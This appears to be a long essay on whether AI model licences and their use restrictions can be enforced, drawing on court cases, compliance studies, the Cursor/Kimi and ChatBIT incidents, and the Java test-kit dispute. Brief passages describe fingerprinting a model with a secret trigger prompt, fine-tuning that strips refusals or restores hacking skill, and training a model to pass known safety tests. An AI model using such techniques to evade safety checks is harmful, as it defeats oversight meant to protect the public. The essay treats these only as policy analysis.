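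The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sided with Neo4j. As the Open Source Initiative's *User beware* explains, the Affero licence forbids "you" to add restrictions and defines "you" as the person receiving the software, so the court concluded that the owner could add any it liked. In a later order, *Neo4j, Inc. v. PureThink, LLC et al* (2023), the court described the licence as letting a user remove a further restriction. The dispute is therefore about whether the owner's addition counts as a further restriction. The Software Freedom Conservancy argues that it does. Neo4j chose to use the whole licence, including the right of removal, and the Conservancy thinks a court should not release it from that choice.

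An earlier Ninth Circuit decision in the case only kept a preliminary injunction in place, and appeals courts defer heavily to trial judges on such orders, so the full appeal is more important. The Conservancy filed a brief in January 2025, and the Free Software Foundation (2025) followed in March to correct what it called misstatements about the licence. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet.

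The trial court also ruled against Suhy on advertising, holding that it was false to call the stripped version open source, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Court affirms it's false advertising to claim software is Open Source*. Someone who removes the bans from a model's licence and promotes the model as open source could face the same claim, even if copyright does not cover the weights.

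Neo4j's victory may help model developers less than it appears to, because the court relied on the owner's exclusive right to license its copyrighted software on terms of its choosing, and a developer with no copyright in its weights doesn't have that right.

The BigScience licence has no removal clause, so the stranger who ran the mirror had no authority to drop the ban. If the weights are protected, dropping it gave the telehealth company no extra rights. If they are not, the ban does not bind the company, because the company never saw any terms it could have accepted.

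### The same dispute in Germany

If the telehealth company were in Munich, the developer would face similar doubts about copyright. European law protects an author's own intellectual creation, and the scholars Henderson and Lemley cite on EU law also doubt that weights qualify. German courts have been friendly to open-source licences. In 2004, the Munich Regional Court enforced the General Public License against Sitecom, a seller of network equipment. That licence ends automatically when someone breaks it, and the court accepted that Sitecom had lost its permission. The BigScience licence has no such clause for forbidden uses. German law also lets copyright owners divide their rights by type of use in a way that binds everyone only if the types are technically and economically distinct. Medical software might qualify as a distinct type, but harassment would not.

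A contract claim would be simpler in one respect, because German law has no equivalent of the American conflict between federal copyright law and state contract law. But German courts review standard terms closely, even between businesses. They disregard surprising clauses and strike down clauses that put the other side at an unreasonable disadvantage. A clear ban on interpreting medical results would probably pass this review more easily than a right to restrict the model remotely. The developer would still have to prove that the company had agreed, and the missing licence file would weaken its case as much as it would in California.

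A company that hosts downloaded weights might face more legal risk from songwriters than from the developer who wrote the licence. On 31 July 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled largely in favour of GEMA, a German music rights society, in a case against Suno over six songs. The court held that a model hosted on German servers infringes if it has memorised protected works, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026). The judgment is not final, and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) notes that a similar 2025 ruling against OpenAI is under appeal. If the reasoning survives, a company that hosts the weights in Germany could infringe the rights of people whose work the model memorised, even if the developer has no copyright in the weights.

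## What happens when model licences are broken

When someone breaks a model licence, usually nothing happens. Applications built on restricted models seldom pass on the models' terms, and developers rarely learn how other people use their weights. In the two best-known disputes, the developer issued a public statement and took no reported legal action. The terms may still influence careful companies, though there is little evidence that they do.

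### How licence terms get lost

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from datasets to models to applications. They collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face up to April 2025. They took the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub, the main public site for program code, for Python files that named them. A file might mention a model only in a comment, so they checked each file against about 11,000 known ways of running a model in code. This left 6,999 models in use across 136,375 repositories. Finally, they used a scanning program to identify the licences in each repository.

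The researchers found a licence conflict in 128,568 (35.5%) of 362,424 links between a model and an application. In 85% of the conflicts, the model had a licence written for machine learning, such as a RAIL or Llama licence, and the application had a permissive one. Developers retained only 0.4% of these machine-learning licences in their applications, compared with 6.7% of non-commercial licences and 25.3% of copyleft licences.

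The 35.5% figure probably overstates the number of breaches. Many applications contain only a line of code that downloads the model from Hugging Face when the program runs. The programmer has not distributed the weights, so a duty to pass on the bans, like the one in the BigScience licence, may never arise. The figure also depends on what counts as a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues assumed that an application must include the model's licence terms, even if its own code has a different licence. When they used the European Commission's compatibility table, which has no rules for machine-learning licences, the share of conflicts fell to 3.2%.

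They also estimated that developers could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts by choosing a different licence for the application. That suggests developers are careless more than defiant, and a programmer who picks MIT out of habit is easier to correct than one who has read the restrictions and decided to ignore them.

The same five researchers later tested a much easier duty. The MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD licences require people who redistribute the work to keep the licence text and the copyright notice. For *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, published in February 2026, the researchers assembled 124,278 chains, each linking a dataset, a model and an application. In 28,724 of these chains, all three had one of the permissive labels. The researchers then looked for a nearly complete licence text and a notice naming the copyright holder:

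| Item | Number checked | Had both |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 74.2% |

Large companies did no better than hobbyists. Among 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent organisations, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, only seven had both items. Where a model did have both, 121 of 2,104 applications (5.75%) kept its notice. This figure has the same weakness as the earlier one, because an application that only downloads a model may have no duty to reproduce the notice, but the files missing from the models' own pages are harder to excuse.

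The gap between models and applications probably stems partly from different habits on GitHub and Hugging Face. GitHub programmers are used to putting a licence file next to their code. On Hugging Face, a publisher usually names the licence in the model's description, and only 3% of the datasets and models with licence information kept it in a separate file. This matters little for MIT, since most programmers know roughly what it allows, but a newcomer can't learn from the label "openrail" that the licence forbids thirteen uses.

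Neither study measured whether restrictions carry over when someone fine-tunes a model and republishes it. This is hard to trace because only 29.6% of models on Hugging Face name a base model, though some of the others don't have one. The closest evidence is from Jewitt and colleagues, who found licence conflicts in 17.5% of 79,667 links from datasets to models.

The two studies also did not look at what people did with the models. A recipe app that uses a RAIL model and omits the licence may have broken the duty to pass on the terms without doing anything the developer would mind, while a company that includes the licence could be using the same model to harass people. The studies therefore measure how well people pass on the terms, which is only a precondition for obeying them.

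### Why developers seldom find out

Measuring forbidden use is harder, because it mostly happens on other people's machines. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, supported behavioural clauses but concluded that tools for checking whether people obey them are "severely lacking". Open-source projects find licence breaches by scanning code, reviewing it by hand and listening to complaints. These methods work fairly well when the breach is in the code, such as a missing notice, but a behavioural clause concerns what happens after the code runs. A scanner can find a program that loads a RAIL model, but the same lines could be used in a museum guide or a system for tracking dissidents.

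McDuff and colleagues suggested better channels for public complaints, modelled on a question-and-answer site for open-source software, and two ways of tracing models. The first is fingerprinting. A developer can, for example, train a model to give a peculiar reply to a secret prompt, then try the prompt on a suspicious product. The second is watermarking, which leaves a hidden statistical pattern in text or images. Each method would reveal something different:

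| Method | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code scanning | Public programs that load the model | The purpose of the program, and all private code |
| Public complaints | Misuse that outsiders notice | Misuse inside an organisation |
| Fingerprinting | The model behind a product, perhaps even after fine-tuning | What customers use the product for |
| Watermarking | Published text or images that came from the model | Output that stays private |

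Watermarks have a further weakness with open weights. Some schemes add the pattern as the program chooses each word, and anyone running the model on their own machine can leave this step out. Other schemes build the mark into the weights, but further training may weaken it.

If a telehealth company used a BigScience model to interpret blood tests, a fingerprint could identify the model, and the company's advertising would show what the service does. Together, these would make a good case that the company had broken the licence. If an employer instead used the model privately to screen job applicants, there would be no public product to test, and rejected applicants could not know which model had assessed them.

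The tracing tools therefore suit terms about credit and payment better than bans on conduct. A developer enforcing a duty to display a model's name mainly needs to know that the model is inside the product, but enforcing a ban on discrimination also requires seeing the decisions made with it. McDuff and colleagues noted that academics and small organisations would struggle most with this, although many of those who write their own RAIL licences are in that group. They expected that some developers would give up on detection and try to "short-circuit" a model, altering it to perform badly in the forbidden area.

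### The Chinese military and Llama

The best-known reported breach of a behavioural clause came to light because the users described it in a paper. Chinese researchers, some of them at the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body, published the paper in June 2024, and Reuters reported on it that November. They had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to make ChatBIT, a chatbot for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta's acceptable use policy forbids military use and espionage.

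Meta told Reuters that any use by the People's Liberation Army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". It also played down the importance of a single outdated model and announced no legal action. Legal action would probably have achieved little. Meta could have ended the researchers' licence and demanded that they delete the model, but it had no way to check that they had, and a Chinese military institute has little reason to fear an American court judgment.

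A few days later, Meta announced that US defence and security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. This was consistent with the licence, because a developer can waive its own ban. But it makes the ban look less like a judgement that military use is wrong and more like a way of choosing which militaries may use the model. The ban did not stop the user Meta objected to, but it gave American contractors, who have lawyers and government customers, a reason to wait for permission.

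### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

The dispute over Composer 2 was about attribution rather than how the model was used. Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot's licence for K2.5 kept the display rule from K2, which requires products earning more than $20 million a month to show the model's name prominently. Cursor was well above that threshold, having announced annualised revenue of more than $1 billion the previous November.

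A developer called Fynn discovered the connection within hours. VentureBeat reports that Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through an intercepting program and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5" in one of the requests. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it for Composer 2. If Cursor had renamed the model or blocked the interception from the start, Fynn's method would have failed, though a fingerprint might still have revealed the connection if Moonshot had put one in the model.

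Fynn's post attracted 2.6 million views, and Cursor confirmed the connection the same day. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission a mistake. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), another executive, Lee Robinson, said that only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model went into the Kimi base. That may fairly describe Cursor's contribution, but the duty to display the name still applies because it also covers derivative works. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names K2.5 and says the company chose it after testing possible base models on several qualities, including knowledge of code.

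In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi had provided the foundation. It added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

It is therefore unclear whether Cursor broke the licence. VentureBeat says only that Cursor may not have met the attribution requirement at first. The partnership may have had its own terms, which may not have required Cursor to display the name. Or the requirement may have applied and Moonshot may have chosen not to enforce it. Moonshot had a good commercial reason to be lenient, because millions of people learned from the story that a leading American product was built on its model.

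### Lawsuits and takedowns

Published accounts of these licences do not mention any lawsuit or takedown that relied on a behavioural use clause. McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had tested the clauses in court, which agrees with what Henderson and Lemley found. Both accounts are more than a year old, so there may have been a case since. Developers and platforms can also settle complaints privately, and model pages are often deleted without a public explanation.

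Meta did obtain a takedown on a different ground, copyright. In March 2023, it sent GitHub a notice about a tool for downloading leaked weights of the first LLaMA model, which Meta had given only to approved researchers. Because the complaint was about copying and distribution, Meta did not have to prove that anyone had used the model for a forbidden purpose, which would have been far harder.

### What the clauses can do without a lawsuit

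A licence clause can change the behaviour of people who take licences seriously, even if nobody enforces it in court. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research group, first published its training dataset Dolma under a licence with behavioural restrictions. The institute had set the restrictions itself and could have ignored them, but it moved the dataset to an open data licence before releasing its OLMo models under Apache 2.0. McDuff and colleagues report that the change enabled that release.

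Companies with legal departments have more reason than most to be careful, because an investor or a large customer may ask what a product is built on, and an unlicensed use could delay a sale even if no developer ever sued. Cursor's access to K2.5 through an authorised partner, Fireworks, is consistent with this, though Cursor may have chosen Fireworks mainly for its computing services. None of the compliance studies compared large firms with small ones, so the idea that licences deter companies with legal departments remains a plausible guess. The omission of licence files by 15 organisations from their own releases also suggests that a company with lawyers won't necessarily get the details right.

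Even if a use restriction deters people, it deters law-abiding users more than malicious ones. A hospital may avoid a useful model because its lawyers cannot tell whether a ban on medical advice covers the hospital's plans, whereas a fraudster will not ask a lawyer. Unless the developer has drafted it narrowly, the clause may therefore prevent a good deal of lawful and valuable use for each harmful use it stops.

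The clauses can also help a platform that wants to act. If someone republishes a RAIL model without its restrictions, the original developer can cite the breach and ask Hugging Face to remove the page. A hosting company can notice misuse and close an account more easily than the developer can, because the prompts pass through its machines, although it may have promised customers not to read them. But a platform can usually remove content or close accounts under its own rules, so the licence often just gives it a second reason to do so.

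Some developers seem to want the clauses mainly to make a statement. One of the four people McDuff and colleagues interviewed for their 2024 paper saw a "need for people to think about how to use [models] responsibly". A written ban also lets a developer distance itself from misuse. Meta did this when it called the Chinese army's use unauthorised, which protects Meta's reputation more than it protects anyone from the chatbot.

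Public pressure was more effective in Cursor's case. The company admitted its omission within hours, although Moonshot never accused it of anything. Programmers widely agree that people should credit the work they build on, and the licence gave Cursor's critics a precise sentence to quote. Such a norm works when the user cares what the people who hold it think. There is no similar agreement on banning military use, and the Chinese researchers' colleagues presumably saw nothing wrong with ChatBIT.

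### Removing the skill instead of forbidding the use

When it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI tried a safeguard that does not depend on anyone's cooperation. It measured how well the model could write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw, and deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) links the decision to growing fears that more autonomous AI could greatly increase hacking.

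Constantin reports that removing cyberattack material from the training data lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, so it failed about twice as often. A licence ban on malware, like BigCode's, would have left the score at 90.5% for a criminal who ignored it.

However, the previous model, Kimi K3, had scored only 33%. The new model would have gained 57.5 percentage points without the removal, which reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro still gets a far better hacking tool than Moonshot offered in July. This is probably because finding and exploiting a flaw takes the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Moonshot could probably have reduced the score further only by making the model worse at the work its customers want.

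The reduction may not last either, because a skilled user can fine-tune the weights on hacking material and Moonshot cannot prevent it. After testing K3, the UK government's AI Security Institute warned that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder. Still, restoring the missing skill would take some effort and expertise, which ignoring a licence does not.

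The removal also affects honest users. Filtering the training data restricts everyone who leaves the weights unchanged, whatever their purpose, so a security firm that tests its clients' networks with their permission gets the same weakened model as a thief. A licence could distinguish between good and bad purposes and exempt the firm by name, but the developer cannot make people obey it.

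## What the Java case shows about model licences

Sun's limit on Harmony takes the same basic form as a modern ban on using a model for surveillance or medical advice. In both cases, the owner shares something useful but restricts what others may use it for. Nobody seems to have compared the two in print, so critics have not yet had a chance to test the comparison. Burch came closest in his 2023 talk, when he asked whether AI projects were repeating older licensing mistakes, but his example was the JSON licence and its "Good, not Evil" line. The Java case is a fairly good guide to whether open projects can build on restricted models, but a poor guide to whether model developers can enforce the restrictions.

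### The argument from analogy

Someone who sees Harmony as a warning about model licences could argue as follows:

1. If an open project needs something that comes with a limit on use, the project cannot distribute its work openly.
2. A behavioural use clause is a limit on use.
3. Therefore an open project that needs restricted weights cannot distribute its work openly.

The Java record supports the claim about open projects only in a narrower form. The Apache Software Foundation published builds of Harmony for years under its ordinary licence, but it could not give users the rights that came with passing the test kit without accepting Sun's limit on use. This shows that a limit on use stops a project from openly distributing whatever the limit covers. Sun's limit covered a legal assurance about Harmony, whereas a limit in a model licence covers the fine-tuned model itself.

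Behavioural use clauses are limits on use by their own wording, and the Java record has no bearing on that classification. The open-source definitions treat a ban on a kind of conduct the same as a ban on a kind of device.

The conclusion covers only projects that need the weights. A project that offers a restricted model as an optional extra can leave the model out of its releases. But a fine-tuned version of a BigScience model contains the restricted weights, so a project that publishes one has to include them.

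Apache still reasons in much the same way. In August 2026, the Apache Software Foundation (2026) reviewed the terms of many AI tools in a draft meant to help volunteers decide whether they may contribute model-written code. The draft blocks code from Llama 4, BigCode's StarCoder models and the original DeepSeek V3, whose use restrictions expressly extend to its output. It allows code from DeepSeek V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which have MIT licences.

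A companion draft, the Apache Software Foundation's *Generative AI Tool Terms*, explains the test. Rules about a contributor's own use of a tool are acceptable, but "rules that travel with the output" are not. Google's Gemma 4 passes even though its page links to a list of prohibited uses, because that list is not part of the model's Apache 2.0 licence and binds only the person running the model. Sun's terms would have failed because they restricted Apache and also limited what Harmony's users could do with the tested software. Both drafts are still under review and concern generated code, not weights, so they are better evidence of Apache's reasoning than of how it would rule on a particular model.

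### What the owner still holds

Sun attached its field-of-use restriction to a test kit, whereas a model licence attaches one to the weights. The lesson therefore applies more strongly to anyone who fine-tunes a model. Harmony's developers had their own code and could release it untested without accepting Sun's restriction. A start-up that has fine-tuned a BigScience model has no such option, because its weights are mostly BigScience's work.

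The Java case applies less to people who train a model from scratch. Harmony's developers wrote their code independently and still needed Sun's permission, because the Java rules tied the patent rights to the test kit. No model developer controls a test that every rival model has to pass. A project that can afford to train its own weights can ignore other developers' licences, unless it trains on the outputs of a restricted model.

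Sun also had the advantage of not needing to act. Apache needed a licence, Sun would not offer one that Apache could accept, and Harmony stayed uncertified. A model developer, by contrast, releases the weights first, so a user who breaks the licence can keep using the model unless the developer finds them and wins in court. Henderson and Lemley warn that restrictions on the public's use of AI may rest on "a house of cards".

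The Java case is a weak guide to enforcing model licences. Sun's restriction worked because Sun could withhold the test kit, which Apache still wanted. A developer that has published its weights usually has little left to withhold. A large hosting company may still want technical help from Moonshot AI or early access to its next model, which Moonshot can refuse. But a clinic that has downloaded a translation model probably wants nothing more from BigScience.

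### Purpose, promises and substitutes

Sun and Oracle defended their limit as a way to protect compatibility and income, while the drafters of the RAIL licences want to prevent harm. Motive doesn't affect whether a licence is open source, so the lesson about openness still holds. Sun's restriction was wrong, but that doesn't show that model restrictions are. Running a tested copy of Harmony on a shopping-mall kiosk would have hurt nobody except Sun. The comments made when the executive committee voted on Java SE 7 in 2010 also wouldn't be much of an argument against a ban on harassment. Red Hat hoped that future specification leads would put the Java community ahead of one member's ability to "monetise the platform", according to the comments in *Java SE 7/8 passed*. SAP thought that innovation outside OpenJDK would outweigh the risk of incompatible versions.

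The purpose of a restriction also affects how people can settle a dispute over it. A kiosk maker that wanted Java could pay Sun, but a charity that wants to help a refugee with an asylum form cannot easily buy an exemption from BigScience's ban, partly because selling exemptions would cast doubt on the developer's reasons for the ban. It may therefore be harder to get an exemption from a badly drafted safety clause than from a commercial one.

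Some model licences have purposes much closer to Sun's. Businesses that host models or sell AI coding assistants need a separate licence from Alibaba for the largest Qwen3.8 model once their revenue passes $50 million in twelve months. Like Sun, Alibaba generally gives its technology away but reserves the markets where it expects to be paid. The Java case applies to licences like this with few changes.

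Sun had also promised to allow open-source implementations, which most developers of restricted models have not done. In *The ASF’s Position on Oracle’s TCK License*, the Apache Software Foundation says that it nearly left the Java Community Process in 2002. It stayed after Sun agreed, in a side letter, to interpret the restrictions in its test-kit licences so that they would not limit independent open-source implementations. Much of Apache's later complaint was that Sun had broken this promise. BigScience put its bans in the licence when it released the model, so a project that disliked them could choose another model before investing any work. The complaint against BigScience is therefore much weaker than the one against Sun.

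Oracle's test-kit licence requires anyone who tests software with the kit to keep that software compliant with every later version of the specification. Sun had relaxed this duty for Apache in a side letter, but after Oracle bought Sun, Apache no longer felt it could rely on the letter. Model users take a similar risk if they rely on a developer's blog post saying it will not enforce a ban against, say, academic researchers, because the developer or a new owner may later decide to enforce it. Researchers would be much safer with an exemption in an irrevocable licence.

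Harmony had a free substitute, OpenJDK, and IBM moved its engineers there. Restricted models also have substitutes, often under more permissive terms. Developers who left Harmony for OpenJDK were joining Sun's own project, whereas a project that avoids Llama 4 can use a model from one of Meta's competitors, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro or OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Fontana recommends Apache 2.0 as one good licence for weights because people in software and AI already use and understand it.

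Klyman (2024) suggests in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that some developers leave out use policies because a customer's cautious lawyers might otherwise recommend a different model. The lesson of the Java case is weaker where such substitutes exist, because one restrictive developer cannot delay open projects for long. The restriction is also less effective, because the people it is meant to stop can switch models just as easily.

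How much this helps depends on how good the substitutes are. Apache's draft allows code from the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model but not from the 2.4-trillion-parameter one. A project that needs the larger model is closer to Harmony's position.

### Scrupulous and defiant users

No court ever upheld Sun's field-of-use restriction, but it stopped Apache because Apache took it seriously. The Apache Software Foundation's minutes for December 2010 quote a developer who saw no point in an uncertified release that "no one (with more to lose?) would risk using". But Google, which had a lot to lose, was already shipping Apache Harmony's library in Android without certification.

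Google is an imperfect example of defiance because it had made no promise to Sun. It also spent more than ten years in court before it won, and a small company that copied it would have faced a similar legal risk without the money to defend itself. The restriction therefore stopped people who respected it and probably some who could not afford to fight, but not a company rich enough to do so.

Use restrictions in model licences probably have a similar effect, except that a user can defy them without having Google's money. Someone who runs the weights privately is safe from a lawsuit as long as nobody knows who they are. Klyman expects use policies to restrain companies, which worry about legal risk, but not to change how the average individual behaves.

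Long lists of forbidden uses make this worse. Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers against 127 categories of forbidden use. Developers that publish their weights banned 24.5 categories on average, and those that keep their weights private banned 20. This difference is small compared with the variation within each group, and is partly due to the standard RAIL list. But Klyman also suggests that a ban is less of a burden to a developer that cannot enforce it. Such a developer can add another ban with almost no burden to itself, while every careful company has to pay someone to work out what the ban means.

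Researchers can be among the careful users who hold back. Klyman notes that some developers of research models avoid use policies because a ban could deter people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. A ban would not deter criminals looking for the same weaknesses.

The best reply is that a clause that binds mainly scrupulous people can still prevent a lot of harm, because they cause harm too. A bank that lets a chatbot reject loan applicants, or a clinic that trusts a bad translation, does not intend harm but may never have asked whether the model was fit for the job. A company lawyer who reads a clause about that exact use before the product launches can raise the question in time. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, argues that a credible legal threat can be a surprisingly good deterrent, at least for people whom the courts or public opinion can hold to account.

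This reply is persuasive for harm caused by carelessness, but not for deliberate harm. The Java comparison is least helpful here, because the kiosk makers who obeyed Sun were not preventing any harm to the public. A developer who accepts the reply should write clauses for careless companies, naming a task and explaining why the model is bad at it. A ban on fraud will do much less, because honest companies would not commit fraud anyway.

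Mitchell also describes a stronger licence, which would require distributors to enforce the bans against their own users and report suspected breaches to the original developer, and would let people harmed by misuse sue. These terms would make the threat more credible, but most of the extra work would fall on businesses that obey licences. A start-up that had to police every clinic it supplied might well switch to an MIT-licensed model.

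Chae and colleagues respond to doubts about enforcement by proposing measures that do not depend on lawsuits. Users would have to acknowledge safety information before downloading a model, communities would report misuse, and developers with good records would become more visible. Platforms would remove models that people repeatedly misuse. The acknowledgement affects only people who download the model from a page that requires it. Removal is more useful against people who defy the licence, because a platform can delete a page whether or not its publisher accepts the licence.

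But platforms may not be able to do this consistently. Klyman cites research showing that Hugging Face and GitHub have struggled to enforce even their own rules across thousands of models. Cloud companies also have to deal with policies that differ between developers. Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers, and Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on fewer than 60% of the categories.

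Chae and colleagues suggest comparing rates of misuse over time between models with more and less extensive safeguards. This would be well worth doing, but it would be hard to separate the effect of a licence from differences between the models and between the people who choose them.

### A licence that depends on safety tests

A model developer could try to gain the kind of leverage Sun had by withholding some rights. Suppose a developer publishes a model called Heron and lets anyone copy and change the weights. The developer keeps the trademark on the name and a patent on a technique needed to run the model. It licenses the name, the patent or both only for modified versions that pass its safety tests, which check, for example, that the model refuses to write malware.

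The industry group Khronos already uses most of these legal arrangements for its technical standards. Its agreement with companies that adopt a standard includes a licence for the test software, a trademark licence for products that conform, and an optional exchange of patent licences. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Multiple Conformant OpenXR Implementations Ship* reports that Khronos published the tests for OpenXR, its virtual and augmented reality standard, under the Apache licence, and that companies that want the trademark and patent protection submit their results for approval. The tests check whether a product follows the standard but do not assess its safety.

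#### What the developer could enforce

Suppose a start-up fine-tunes Heron for hospitals, passes the tests and sells the result as Heron Medical. A competitor then sells an untested version under the Heron name. Heron's developer could sue for trademark infringement without showing that copyright covers the weights or that the competitor had agreed to any terms. It could also find the infringement by reading advertisements. Both are advantages over a behavioural use clause. However, the competitor could avoid infringement by renaming its product, and trademark law generally allows truthful statements about what a product is based on.

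A patent would reach further, because a fraudster who removed Heron's refusals and ran the model at home would infringe it whatever the model was called. But the developer would first have to obtain a valid patent, and would have rights only in the countries that granted one. A court might also decide that publishing the weights for everyone gave implied permission to run them. Even with an enforceable patent, the developer could not see what the fraudster was doing.

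A more basic limitation is that tests measure the model, not the user's purpose. The developer can test whether Heron refuses to write malware, because the refusal appears in its answers, but not whether an employer will use an accurate and polite model to screen out applicants of a particular race. Certification could therefore partly replace a ban on malware, but it could not replace a ban on discrimination or surveillance.

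The developer would also have trouble publishing its tests. Khronos can publish its OpenXR tests because a product built to pass them will mostly behave as the standard requires. A company that knew Heron's safety tests could train its version to refuse those exact prompts and little else, so the developer would have to keep some tests secret and replace them regularly. Like Sun, it would then control tests that others could take only on its terms. If it also sold access to its own version of Heron, it would have a commercial reason to make the tests difficult for competitors.

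Approval would not carry over to later versions either, since further fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Khronos has a stricter rule. Its agreement with the X.Org Foundation, which supports open-source graphics software, protects X.Org's own drivers. But according to X.Org's page *The Khronos Group*, hardware makers who want their own trademark and patent licence must submit results under their own names, even if they use X.Org's code. If Heron's developer adopted this rule, a hospital that used the start-up's model unchanged might need its own approval.

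Apache accepted a milder form of this in the Java case, where only people who changed Harmony would have needed to test it again. But people keep finding new ways around a model's refusals, so a safety certifier would also be tempted to impose a permanent duty to update, like the one Apache refused. Few volunteer projects could promise that. The developer could instead approve a numbered version against a dated set of tests, and require new tests only when the project wants to use the name for a new version.

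#### Whether Heron would be open

A model licence could still be open source if the developer withheld only permission to use the model's name. The Open Source Definition allows a licence to require a different name for modified versions, and the Apache licence gives no general permission to use the licensor's trademarks.

Withholding the patent licence would be different, because someone whose modified version failed the tests would have the files but no permission to run them. But the Open Source AI Definition requires that people can use and modify a system without asking for permission.

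Apache was more lenient about Java and accepted that patent rights depended on passing the test kit. But those patents protected a shared specification, and Apache could still license all of its own code freely. Heron's developer would be withholding its own rights in the model it claimed to be giving away.

The developer must therefore choose between an open model with a protected name and a closed one with some power over unwilling users. The name could still be valuable, because a hospital could refuse to buy any version of Heron that had not earned it. That would give suppliers a reason to take the tests while leaving everyone free to use the weights. Chae and colleagues propose safety badges for much the same reason.

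The developer should publish the terms for its tests on the same day as the weights, whatever it holds back. Harmony's developers had been working for more than a year with only Sun's general assurances about the terms when Apache asked for the Java test kit. Red Hat avoided this problem with Bean Validation, a smaller Java specification, by releasing the test kit under the Apache licence, so nobody had to negotiate for it.
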